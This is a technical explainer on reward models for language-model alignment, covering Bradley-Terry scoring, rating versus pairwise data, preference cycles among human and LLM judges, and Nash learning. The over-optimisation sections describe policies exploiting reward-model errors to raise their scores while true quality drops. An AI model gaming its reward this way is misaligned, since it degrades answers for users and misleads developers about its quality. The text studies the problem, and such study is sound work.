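Applying one cut-off to all prompts is also risky because the offset in the scores can differ from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues' best reward model gave scores between −33.50 and 2.65 on a standard test, and they warn that such a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. A developer can keep the best of ten answers to each prompt, but keeping only answers that score above −5 might remove every answer to prompts that ask for recipes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a single Bradley-Terry scale for prompts from different fields to one rating system for chess, Go and poker.

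### The same order with different sizes

Changing the gaps between scores does change the best policy. Suppose a policy can write three responses to a prompt, and the reference policy writes each of them a third of the time. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives:

| Scores of the three responses | Best policy's probabilities | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.27 |
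| 0, 1, 10 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 1.10 |

The scores are in the same order in both rows, but the first policy still varies its answers and the second barely does.

The gaps between scores also affect how much risk is worthwhile. Suppose one policy always writes the middle of three responses, while another writes the worst and the best equally often, perhaps because it tries an ambitious proof that fails half the time. If the responses score 0, 1 and 2, both policies average 1. If they score 0, 1 and 10, the first still averages 1, but the second averages 5.

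In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently judges prefer one to the other, not how much better it is. If 99 judges in 100 prefer the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, the fitted gap is 4.6 points. If 90 in 100 notice that a medical answer gives the wrong dose and prefer the corrected version, the gap is 2.2 points. A policy that maximises the score would gain about twice as much from fixing the spelling as from correcting the dose. Most datasets also contain only one judgment for each pair. The loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so the final gap depends partly on what the model learned from similar pairs and on when training stopped.

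Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a developer can correct the overall scale by trial and error. But no single value of $\beta$ can correct gaps that are too wide only for some prompts or only at one end of the scale. One remedy is to transform the scores with a function that preserves their order. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this reduces overfitting to the reward model and helps when a developer adds up scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose one response scores 10 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while another scores 1 for each. The raw totals are 7 and 2, so the harmful response gets the higher total. Applying the logarithm of the logistic function, which is nearly flat for high scores, to each score before adding changes the totals to −3.05 and −0.63, so the acceptable response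 gets the higher total.

*InfAlign* (2024) converts the scores for each prompt so that the reference policy's responses spread evenly between 0 and 1. A response that scores higher than 90% of them gets 0.9. This removes any constant offset between prompts and converts scores of 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 10 to the same values, but it also discards any real information in the gaps between scores.

### When the right order is enough

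Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs only "order consistency", meaning that it ranks responses in order of their true quality. Any increasing function of the true reward would then work equally well. This is correct for best-of-n sampling, which keeps only the highest-scoring of several responses. For example, it selects the same response whether three responses are scored 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10.

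Reward models are trained on so few comparisons per response that their ability to learn a reliable order needs explaining. In one chatbot arena, where people compare the answers of competing chatbots, 130 chatbots had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each. Estimating $N$ separate strengths takes on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, which is about 900,000 for 80,000 items. A reward-model dataset with 80,000 responses may have only 40,000 comparisons, because each response appears in only one.

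A reward model can learn from single comparisons because it does not estimate a separate strength for each response. It computes the score from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the text, so a comparison between two answers about income tax also changes the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues proved that if the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding, a neural network's predicted score differences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes because the error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-k/(k+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the length of the embedding and $k$ is larger for smoother rewards. With $k=4$ and an embedding of 3,000 numbers, a thousand times as many comparisons reduce this factor by less than 1%. The theorem shows that single comparisons can suffice in principle,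 but the success of real reward models must depend more on embeddings that already separate good answers from bad ones.

If only the order of the scores matters, the Bradley-Terry model is not necessary. Sun and colleagues tried a simpler method that labels each response a winner or a loser, ignores which response it was compared with, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label. The score is the classifier's log-odds of "winner". The method works with any standard classifier, including decision trees.

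They also questioned comparing only responses to the same prompt. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and judges make more mistakes when the gap is small. In one of their examples, judges label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and doubling the spread of quality raises this to 77.8%. Pairing responses to different prompts widens the average gap and also constrains the offsets of different prompts relative to one another.

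Sun and colleagues tested these ideas in more than 12,000 runs with three language models, a fine-tuned version of each, and two datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models served as simulated judges, and 5% to 38% of the labels were wrong. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the researchers measured the improvement with the simulated judge's score.

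Sun and colleagues found that classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models and declined less as the labels got worse. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Training on pairs of responses to different prompts worked better than training on pairs from the same prompt, most clearly when the two responses to a prompt were close in quality. When the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses, mixing prompts helped less but did no evident harm. Random pairs were almost as close in quality as pairs chosen to be similar.

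The simulated judges' error rate depends only on the gap in score, so for the same gap they compare a sonnet with a tax calculation as accurately as they compare two sonnets. This favours mixed pairs in one respect, since people might find it baffling to compare a sonnet with a tax calculation.

The larger claim, that order is enough, does not hold when a policy maximises an average score, as the two rows of the table above show. Sun and colleagues limit the claim to methods such as best-of-n sampling and contextual bandits, where a program picks one action for each situation and the highest-scoring one is best. They did not run reinforcement learning, partly because fine-tuning a separate model for each of the 12,000 setups would have cost too much.

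A reward model can also rank responses almost perfectly and still be useless, even for best-of-n. If it sorts 499 responses perfectly but puts a nonsensical one above them all, it orders 99.6% of the 124,750 pairs correctly. Best-of-n selection from those 500 responses would still pick the nonsensical one.

### Ratings or pairs

If the sizes of rewards matter, ratings might make better training data than choices between two responses, which record only the winner. Earlier comparisons could not settle this because their ratings and preferences came from different prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same prompts and responses. Judges rated two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After cleaning, 6,766 pairs remained for training.

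The team trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Some were regression models trained to predict the helpfulness rating. Others were Bradley-Terry models, which differed in how they used preference strength. The margin version required a wider gap between the two scores when the preference was stronger, and the scaled version multiplied the pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to preference strength.

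| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with the weights pushed further in the direction of the last change | 94.1 |

Regression and the scaled Bradley-Terry model performed about equally well, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the format of the data matters less than using everything the judges recorded. Ratings and choices also complement each other. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, judges still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so the choices contain finer distinctions than the ratings. In early experiments, pairs derived from the ratings gave poorer results than pairs the judges compared directly.

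RewardBench tests only the order within each pair, so it doesn't measure whether a model gets the sizes of its scores right. *HelpSteer2-Preference* therefore leaves open whether regression gives better rewards for reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a different measure from the quality of a policy trained on the scores, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) traces this distinction through several earlier studies.

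In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask when it helps to train on pairs even though every response has a numerical rating. They treat each rating as the sum of two parts, one that depends on the response and one that depends only on the prompt. The second part is another offset, this time in the data, and subtracting two ratings for the same prompt removes it.

For example, two answers to an easy sum might show 1 and 2 steps of working and get ratings of 4 and 5, while two answers to a hard problem show 10 and 11 steps and get ratings of 1 and 2. The extra step adds one point for each prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four ratings slopes downwards by 0.32 points per step, because the hard problem has longer answers and lower ratings. A model that learns from the differences within each prompt finds the correct slope of +1.

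Taking differences also discards information. If nearly all the sampled responses to each prompt are alike, the differences contain little information, and only ratings from different prompts can show what makes a response good. In a synthetic test without prompt effects, Lee and colleagues found that training on single ratings did better in every case they tried. When they made the prompt effects strong enough, training on differences did better.

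Lee and colleagues then sampled responses to 800 training prompts from a small language model and rated them with three existing reward models. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, training on differences led to significantly better choices on new prompts for all three. With 512 responses, it reduced the shortfall from the best available choice by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. People rarely judge 64 answers to one prompt, so the result applies mainly to ratings produced by a program. The theory covers squared differences, and they leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the pairwise logistic loss.

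### Higher scores, worse answers

Every reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that maximises its score will tend to produce responses that the model overrates. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent, follow bell curves and have the same spread. A response that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points above average in true quality, and the other 2 points are error. Picking higher-scoring responses still improves true quality, but only half as fast as the score rises. True quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the responses that judges compared. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising but true quality stalls and then drops.

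Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a simulated judge. A "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled the pairs, and a "proxy" reward model learned from those labels. They then optimised against the proxy and watched the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, while the gain is back to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$. With made-up constants of 1 and 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 20 and has lost all its gains by 148.

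Larger policies gained less from the training but over-optimised by about the same amount. Gao and colleagues also found that, in their setup, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty could still limit how far the policy diverged.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with win rates from an LLM judge in place of the gold score.

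Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. Their argument starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. If true quality follows a bell curve, the comparisons can at best reveal the best of those responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. The KL divergence $K$ sets a limit of its own, so the possible gain is at most

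$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 1,000 relevant comparisons the ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations above average, and moving beyond a divergence of 7.6 cannot raise it. With a million, it is 5.4. A thousand times as much data thus buys 38% more improvement at best.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Their tests used best-of-n sampling and reweighting, which select among the starting policy's own responses. Reinforcement learning can produce responses that the starting policy would almost never write, so their curve may be too optimistic for policies trained that way.

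The usual remedy is to collect comparisons of the new policy's responses and retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that this slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining can make the problem worse. Responses that exploit the reward model's errors fill the new training data, and a reward model too simple to represent true quality may fit that data in a way that preserves those errors.

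The proposed correction accounts for how training on a response would change the reward model, and so penalises responses that the reward model currently overrates. The experiment used a one-billion-parameter policy over 500 rounds. An LLM judge preferred the corrected policy's answers to those of a policy trained the standard way in 63% of decided cases, but this version needed the true preferences to compute its correction. A version that estimated them from changes in the reward model won 55% of decided cases, with 374 ties among 817 prompts, which is weak evidence from a small experiment.

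### Pages written to climb the rankings

Search engines had this problem too. Site owners wanted their pages to appear near the top of the results, so they stuffed those pages with popular search words, added hidden text that only programs could read, and built networks of sites that linked to one another. RankNet's features included the text of incoming links, which anyone who controls enough sites can write. A ranker trained on last year's pages therefore had to rank new pages designed to exploit rankers, much as a reward model has to score the outputs of a policy trained against it.

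The pressure to exploit the score is weaker in search, however. Site owners see only where their pages rank, usually after a delay, and have to guess which change made the difference. A policy in training gets an exact score for every response it tries, and the training program uses those scores to adjust it thousands of times. Search engines can also change the ranker without notice, whereas a policy often trains against a frozen reward model. The damage is easier to undo in search too, because the legitimate pages that spam outranked still exist and an improved ranker can move them back to the top. Once a policy has learned to write for the reward model, it writes that way for everyone, and its developer has to restore an earlier copy or retrain it.

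## Transitive preferences

Numerical scores cannot form a cycle. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C, even if every judge who compared A with C chose C. The logistic formula is stricter, because the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C also determine the probability that A beats C.

### Two probabilities fix the third

The reason is easiest to see in odds, which are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. A score difference of $d$ gives odds of $e^d$. The difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, so the odds multiply:

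$$\frac{P_{AC}}{1-P_{AC}}=\frac{P_{AB}}{1-P_{AB}}\times\frac{P_{BC}}{1-P_{BC}}$$

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6. Both odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, their product is 2.25, and A must beat C with probability 2.25/3.25 = 0.692. Burges and colleagues wrote this consistency condition for RankNet's target probabilities without the odds:

$$P_{AC}=\frac{P_{AB}P_{BC}}{1+2P_{AB}P_{BC}-P_{AB}-P_{BC}}$$

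Confidence builds up along a chain of comparisons, which made the assumption appealing. If 11 responses are in a row and each beats the next with probability 0.6, the first must beat the last with probability 0.98. This is reasonable if each response is slightly more accurate than the next, but much less obvious if one step trades accuracy for warmth and another trades warmth for brevity.

Transitivity has looser versions for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

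| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Weak | Strong | Logistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.692 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C only 55% of the time, a reward model trained on equal numbers of all three pairs would predict about 55% for A against B, 55% for B against C, and 60% for A against C. The model would rank A, B and C correctly, but all three of its predicted probabilities would be wrong.

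Even when preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, a Bradley-Terry model can rank items in the wrong order. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue beats both red and green by three to two, so the majorities put blue first. But if the training data contain every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit orders items by their total wins, which are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. The fitted scores predict that red beats blue 58% of the time, although 60% of the people prefer blue.

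Whether this is a mistake is debatable. Nobody ranks red last, while two people out of five rank blue last, so red is arguably the better compromise. But the choice of a compromise over a majority winner came from the loss function, not from a decision by the developer.

### A cycle that no judge holds

Suppose three judges rank three poems. The first judge ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The first and third judges prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, although no single judge's preferences do.

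If a reward model starts with equal scores for the three poems, it predicts 0.5 for every pair. Comparisons with B raise A's score, because A wins two thirds of them, and comparisons with C lower it by the same amount. The same is true of the other two poems, so all three scores stay equal. Equal scores are the best fit, with a loss of 0.693 per comparison. A model that could predict two thirds for each majority preference would have a loss of 0.637.

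RankNet accepts contradictory training pairs, but its scores cannot represent a cycle. If one judge always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, and it is still 0.693. A model that could represent the cycle could bring the loss close to zero.

A single person can end up with a cycle by following a sensible rule. Take a judge who picks the more accurate of two responses unless the accuracies differ by no more than 0.1, in which case the warmer one wins:

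| | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Response B | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Response C | 0.7 | 0.7 |

This judge prefers B to A and C to B for warmth, but A to C for accuracy. Tversky (1969) is the classic reference for such cycles in one person's preferences, and recent work on reward models still cites it, including *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

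Both kinds of cycle look the same in a dataset that does not record who made each judgment, but they need different remedies. A model given the identity of each of the three judges could predict every choice among the poems by assigning each poem an ordinary score for each judge. Including the judge's identity does not help when a single judge's own choices form a cycle.

Group cycles also become more likely as the number of responses grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under random preferences, three responses have at least a fixed chance of forming a cycle. A larger set contains more separate groups of three, each of which could form a cycle. If three judges rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of their rankings produce a cycle, a 5.6% chance. With 30 responses, the chance of at least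 one cycle is at least 43%. Real judges don't rank at random, and nearly all of them would put a correct answer above an incorrect one, so these percentages illustrate how the risk grows but are not reliable estimates of its actual size.

### Judges of web pages rarely contradict themselves

Search researchers had a practical reason to care about transitivity, because a sorting procedure can skip most pairs only if judges are consistent.

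Rorvig (1990), in *The simple scalability of documents*, tested a general theory of measurement on documents by showing judges their abstracts. The theory implies that preferences are transitive, and Rorvig concluded that it applies to documents "with some reservations". According to Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, Rorvig considered transitivity necessary for estimating a document's usefulness from preferences. He also expected a collection built from such judgments to cost much more than existing ones.

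*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) provides the most detailed evidence. Six Microsoft employees with experience judging web pages assessed results for 51 queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine. Most of the queries were vague or had many possible meanings. For each query, the researchers took the top five pages from Google, Yahoo! and Microsoft's Live Search, an average of 11.9 different pages. The judges graded pages on a five-point scale for some queries and chose the better of two pages for others. For a third set, they also chose between two pages but could say that one was definitely better. They could not call two pages equal, but they could mark a page as bad, which removed it from later comparisons.

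The judges' preferences were transitive in over 99% of triples on average, and in at least 98% for every judge. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

The procedure probably helped keep the judges' preferences transitive. After each choice, the preferred page stayed on the screen and a new page replaced the other, so a judge compared one page with several others in a row and could remember earlier decisions. All the judges also had the same guidelines, which covered topic, ease of finding the relevant content, trust in the site and the likely intent of the query. They had to weigh several qualities, as judges of chatbot responses do, and still produced almost no cycles.

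Different judges agreed much less often. When one judge preferred a page, a second judge preferred the same page about 75% of the time. Carterette and colleagues also derived pairs from the five-point grades, choosing at random when two pages had the same grade, and agreement on those pairs was only about 66%. That difference depends on the random choices. If two judges would agree on more than about 80% of the equally graded pairs, agreement would be higher for the derived pairs than for the direct choices. Direct choices were also faster, taking a median of 2.9 seconds, compared with 6.3 for a grade. Familiarity with the pages explains part of this, but even choices involving a page the judge had not seen before took a median of 3.9 seconds.

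Each judge can be almost perfectly consistent while different judges agree 75% of the time, because each judge ranks the items in a different order. A dataset that pools their judgments can still contain group cycles like the one among the three poems.

### Few measurements of people judging responses

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment at any scale with people and chatbot responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) mentions the "absence of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences." Many papers nevertheless treat cycles in human preferences as established. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) do so in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explaining that different attributes can dominate different comparisons. This mechanism is plausible, and the accuracy-and-warmth judge above is an example of it, but it doesn't show how often cycles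 occur.

The usual ways of collecting data make it hard to measure how often preferences form cycles. Detecting a cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt and a separate judgment of each pair, but a typical reward-model dataset has two responses per prompt and one comparison. When there are more responses, judges often rank or rate them, as InstructGPT's judges did, so a judge who would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A in direct comparisons cannot record the cycle.

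Some researchers have therefore constructed cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts with UltraFeedback, where every response has separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It switches the criterion from pair to pair, so that A might beat B on honesty and B might beat C on helpfulness, and keeps the groups of responses that form a cycle. The four resulting datasets, of 216 to 363 examples each, are useful for testing whether a model can learn a cycle, but they are not evidence that judges produce cycles.

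*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using triples of choices to check the consistency of people who judge computer-generated text. This is cheaper than asking them the same questions again later. A cycle, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, may mean that the judge was careless or drifted from one criterion to another, for example from grammar to content. Researchers could determine which by measurement for web pages, and the same measurement would be feasible for chatbot responses.

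### Cycles among LLM judges

Most of the numbers on preference cycles come from LLM judges, which are cheap enough to compare every pair. These numbers describe how LLMs behave when they stand in for people, but don't establish whether people would produce cycles on the same responses.

Random variation alone can produce many cycles. The judge from the beginning prefers A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with 0.6 and A to C with 0.692, and makes each choice independently. This judge fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly, yet single judgments of the three pairs form a cycle 22% of the time. If the first two probabilities are 0.9 instead and the judge still fits the model, the rate falls to 2%. The number of cycles therefore depends on how close the responses are, as well as on how well a score can describe the judge.

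*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM judge compares chatbots' answers to a list of instructions. The researchers took three chatbots at a time and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge their answers in pairs. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. The table gives the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences were intransitive.

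| How good the three chatbots are | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A far better than B, B far better than C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| A far better than B, B close to C | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A close to B, B far better than C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.5% | 20.9% |

The weaker judge's rates are not far below the 25% expected from coin tosses, and they barely change with the quality of the chatbots. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not tell the answers apart, so biases such as a preference for one position decided the outcome. Position bias also contributed to GPT-4-Turbo's cycles but did not explain all of them.

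They also tested the consistency condition. An LLM judge's preference comes with a probability, so they could use the probabilities for any two pairs to calculate the one implied for the third, then measure how far the judge's actual probability was from it. On their scale, where zero is a perfect fit, GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.11 and 0.14 and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 0.26.

When they averaged over all instructions and compared whole chatbots, the cycles disappeared, but rankings still depended on which chatbot served as the fixed opponent. They then compared every chatbot with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results, which raised the rank correlation with a human-judged leaderboard from 95.0% to 96.4%. Although the Bradley-Terry model assumes transitive preferences, this method fixed a problem caused by intransitive judgments because the ranking no longer depended on a single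 opponent.

Other studies find similar or lower rates for strong judges. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o's averaged judgments on a five-point preference scale were intransitive in 2.0% of triples. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude triples whose first two comparisons already rule out a cycle, so they are higher than rates over all triples would be.

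Averages can hide a few very bad cases. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four LLM judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. In the worst case, 30.4% of the triples were cycles.

A measure from 1940s statistics puts that last number in perspective. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, explain how to count cycles from the number of wins alone. Every triple without a cycle has exactly one item that beats the other two, and an item with $s_i$ wins fills that role in $s_i(s_i-1)/2$ triples. The number of cycles among $n$ items is therefore

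$$T=\binom{n}{3}-\sum_i\frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}$$

The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the largest possible number. Eight summaries form 56 triples, of which at most 20 can be cycles. The worst document had 17, so its coefficient is 0.15, and the judge's choices contain almost no usable order. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* rejects random noise as the explanation for such documents. Removing cycles from the rankings did not improve their agreement with human grades for coherence, and the paper suggests using cycles to flag documents on which the judge is unreliable.

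A judge can also be unreliable without producing any cycles. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a program could order the items at random and answer every comparison from that order. Its answers would be consistent within a run, but the next run would give an unrelated ranking. In their experiments, where language models prioritized homeless households or emergency patients, Llama had the fewest cycles but Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run.

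According to *ELSPR* (2025), LLM judges are prone to cycles when responses are so close in quality that the judge can't perceive the difference, and when responses differ strongly in style, for example if one is concise and rigorous and another is vivid and elaborate. Better judging could remove the first kind of cycle, so only the second is a reason to replace the score.

Some evidence suggests that a language model's choices mix several preference orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had open-weight models choose between all pairs of items in four collections, using four wordings and presenting each pair in both orders. Two collections concerned facts (populations and half-lives), one contained jokes, and one contained dilemmas about whom to sacrifice. Several hidden orderings predicted the choices better than one did. None of the items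 is a response to a user, so the result does not apply directly to reward models.

### Scores that depend on both responses

A general preference model can represent cycles without reading two responses together. It assigns each response a short list of numbers, called a vector, in place of a single score. The score for a pair is

$$s(y,y')=v_y^{\top}W\,v_{y'}$$

where $v_y$ and $v_{y'}$ are the two vectors and $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. Exchanging the two responses therefore reverses the sign of $s$. The logistic function turns $s$ into a probability as before, and the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1.

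A model with two numbers per response can represent each one as a point on a circle. The pair score is then a strength, $\lambda$, multiplied by the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. If the three poems are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the angles from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A are all 120 degrees, whose sine is 0.866. With $\lambda = 0.8$, each pair score is 0.693 and each probability is two thirds, so the model reproduces the three judges' majorities exactly and reaches the loss of 0.637 that single scores could not.

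The ordinary reward model is a special case. If each vector consists of the response's score and the number 1, the formula reduces to the difference between the two scores.

Judging takes little extra computation. The language model processes each response only once, as it does for a single score, and comparing two vectors takes a few multiplications.

Two numbers per response are not always enough. On the circle, a response beats everything within the 180 degrees ahead of it. Three poems spaced 120 degrees apart don't fit in any half of the circle, so it can't represent a fourth poem that beats all three. Huang and colleagues prove that four numbers can represent a response that beats every member of some cycles, but that for any fixed vector length there are cycles for which this is impossible. This is a drawback because a clear winner among several mediocre answers is probably more common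 than a cycle.

### Training without a score to maximise

A general preference model says which of two responses is likely to win, but reinforcement learning needs something to increase. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the chance of beating an opponent. The opponent is another policy, $\pi'$, and training looks for the policy that does best against the most dangerous opponent:

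$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,P(y\text{ beats }y')\,\pi'(y')$$

In the three-poem example, a policy that always writes A wins only a third of the time against one that always writes C. A policy that writes each poem a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent. No policy can guarantee more than that, because the opponent could copy it. When both sides use this mixed policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing its policy alone.

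Self-play is one way of getting there. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, a preference model compares them, and training makes each response more likely the more often it beats the others. Suppose the policy currently writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 43% and C 57%, so C becomes more common. As C spreads, B becomes the better reply, since B beats C. The policy may keep cycling this way, and Huang and colleagues' convergence proof covers the average of all the policies during training, not the last one. Raheja and Pochhi list a method called EGPO whose last policy does converge.

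Maura-Rivero and colleagues connect Nash learning to voting theory. A maximal lottery picks the winner of an election at random, with probabilities chosen so that voters on balance do not prefer any other lottery. If one option beats every other by a majority, it wins with probability 1. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery spreads the probability over several options. They prove that Nash learning leads to a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent between two options pick each equally often.

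They tested this with a two-billion-parameter model that had to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 artificial comparisons per experiment. When the simulated people's preferences formed a cycle, the policy trained on an ordinary reward model almost always named green, while the policy trained by self-play named each colour about a third of the time. With the five people from the earlier example, the reward-model policy named red and the self-play policy named blue. Removing green, which hardly anyone wanted, from the options changed the reward-model policy's answer from red to blue.

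The Bradley-Terry fit itself would give all three colours equal scores, and the best policy under a KL penalty would then be the reference policy. The collapse onto green happens because a trained reward model's scores are never exactly equal. If one colour ends up 0.1 ahead and $\beta$ is 0.02, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. A stronger penalty would prevent this, but it would also keep the policy close to the reference policy.

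Randomising works for favourite colours and might work for poems. It is harder to defend for advice, because two people with the same question would get different answers without knowing about each other. A lottery is also based on majority preferences, so the two people in five who rank blue last have no influence on the answer. Anyone who thought red was a fair compromise will see this as a drawback.

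### Splitting preferences into a score and a cycle

Any set of pair scores for three responses divides neatly into a part that single scores can express and a part that they cannot. Suppose the pair scores are 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. Going round the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. For single scores, this sum has to be zero, which is the consistency condition again in another form. Spreading the 1.5 evenly over the loop gives a cyclic part of 0.5 per pair:

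| Pair | Pair score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The transitive part corresponds to scores of 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C.

Huang and colleagues built a reward model with this structure, which they call the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. Its pair score is an ordinary difference between two scores plus the skew-symmetric term of a general preference model:

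$$s(y,y')=r(y)-r(y')+v_y^{\top}W\,v_{y'}$$

One language model produces the scores and the vectors, and another component sets the strength of the cyclic term for each prompt. The vectors have a fixed length, so the cyclic term has a maximum size for each prompt. A response with a large enough score therefore beats every member of a cycle, which solves the problem of the fourth poem. On artificial data containing one clear winner and a cycle, the hybrid learned faster and more accurately than a general preference model with four numbers per response.

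The gains on real data were modest. Huang and colleagues trained all the models on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| General preference model, 2 numbers | 55.3 | 70.1 |
| General preference model, 4 numbers | 56.4 | 69.7 |
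| Score plus 2 numbers | 57.6 | 71.0 |
| Score plus 4 numbers | 57.1 | 70.7 |

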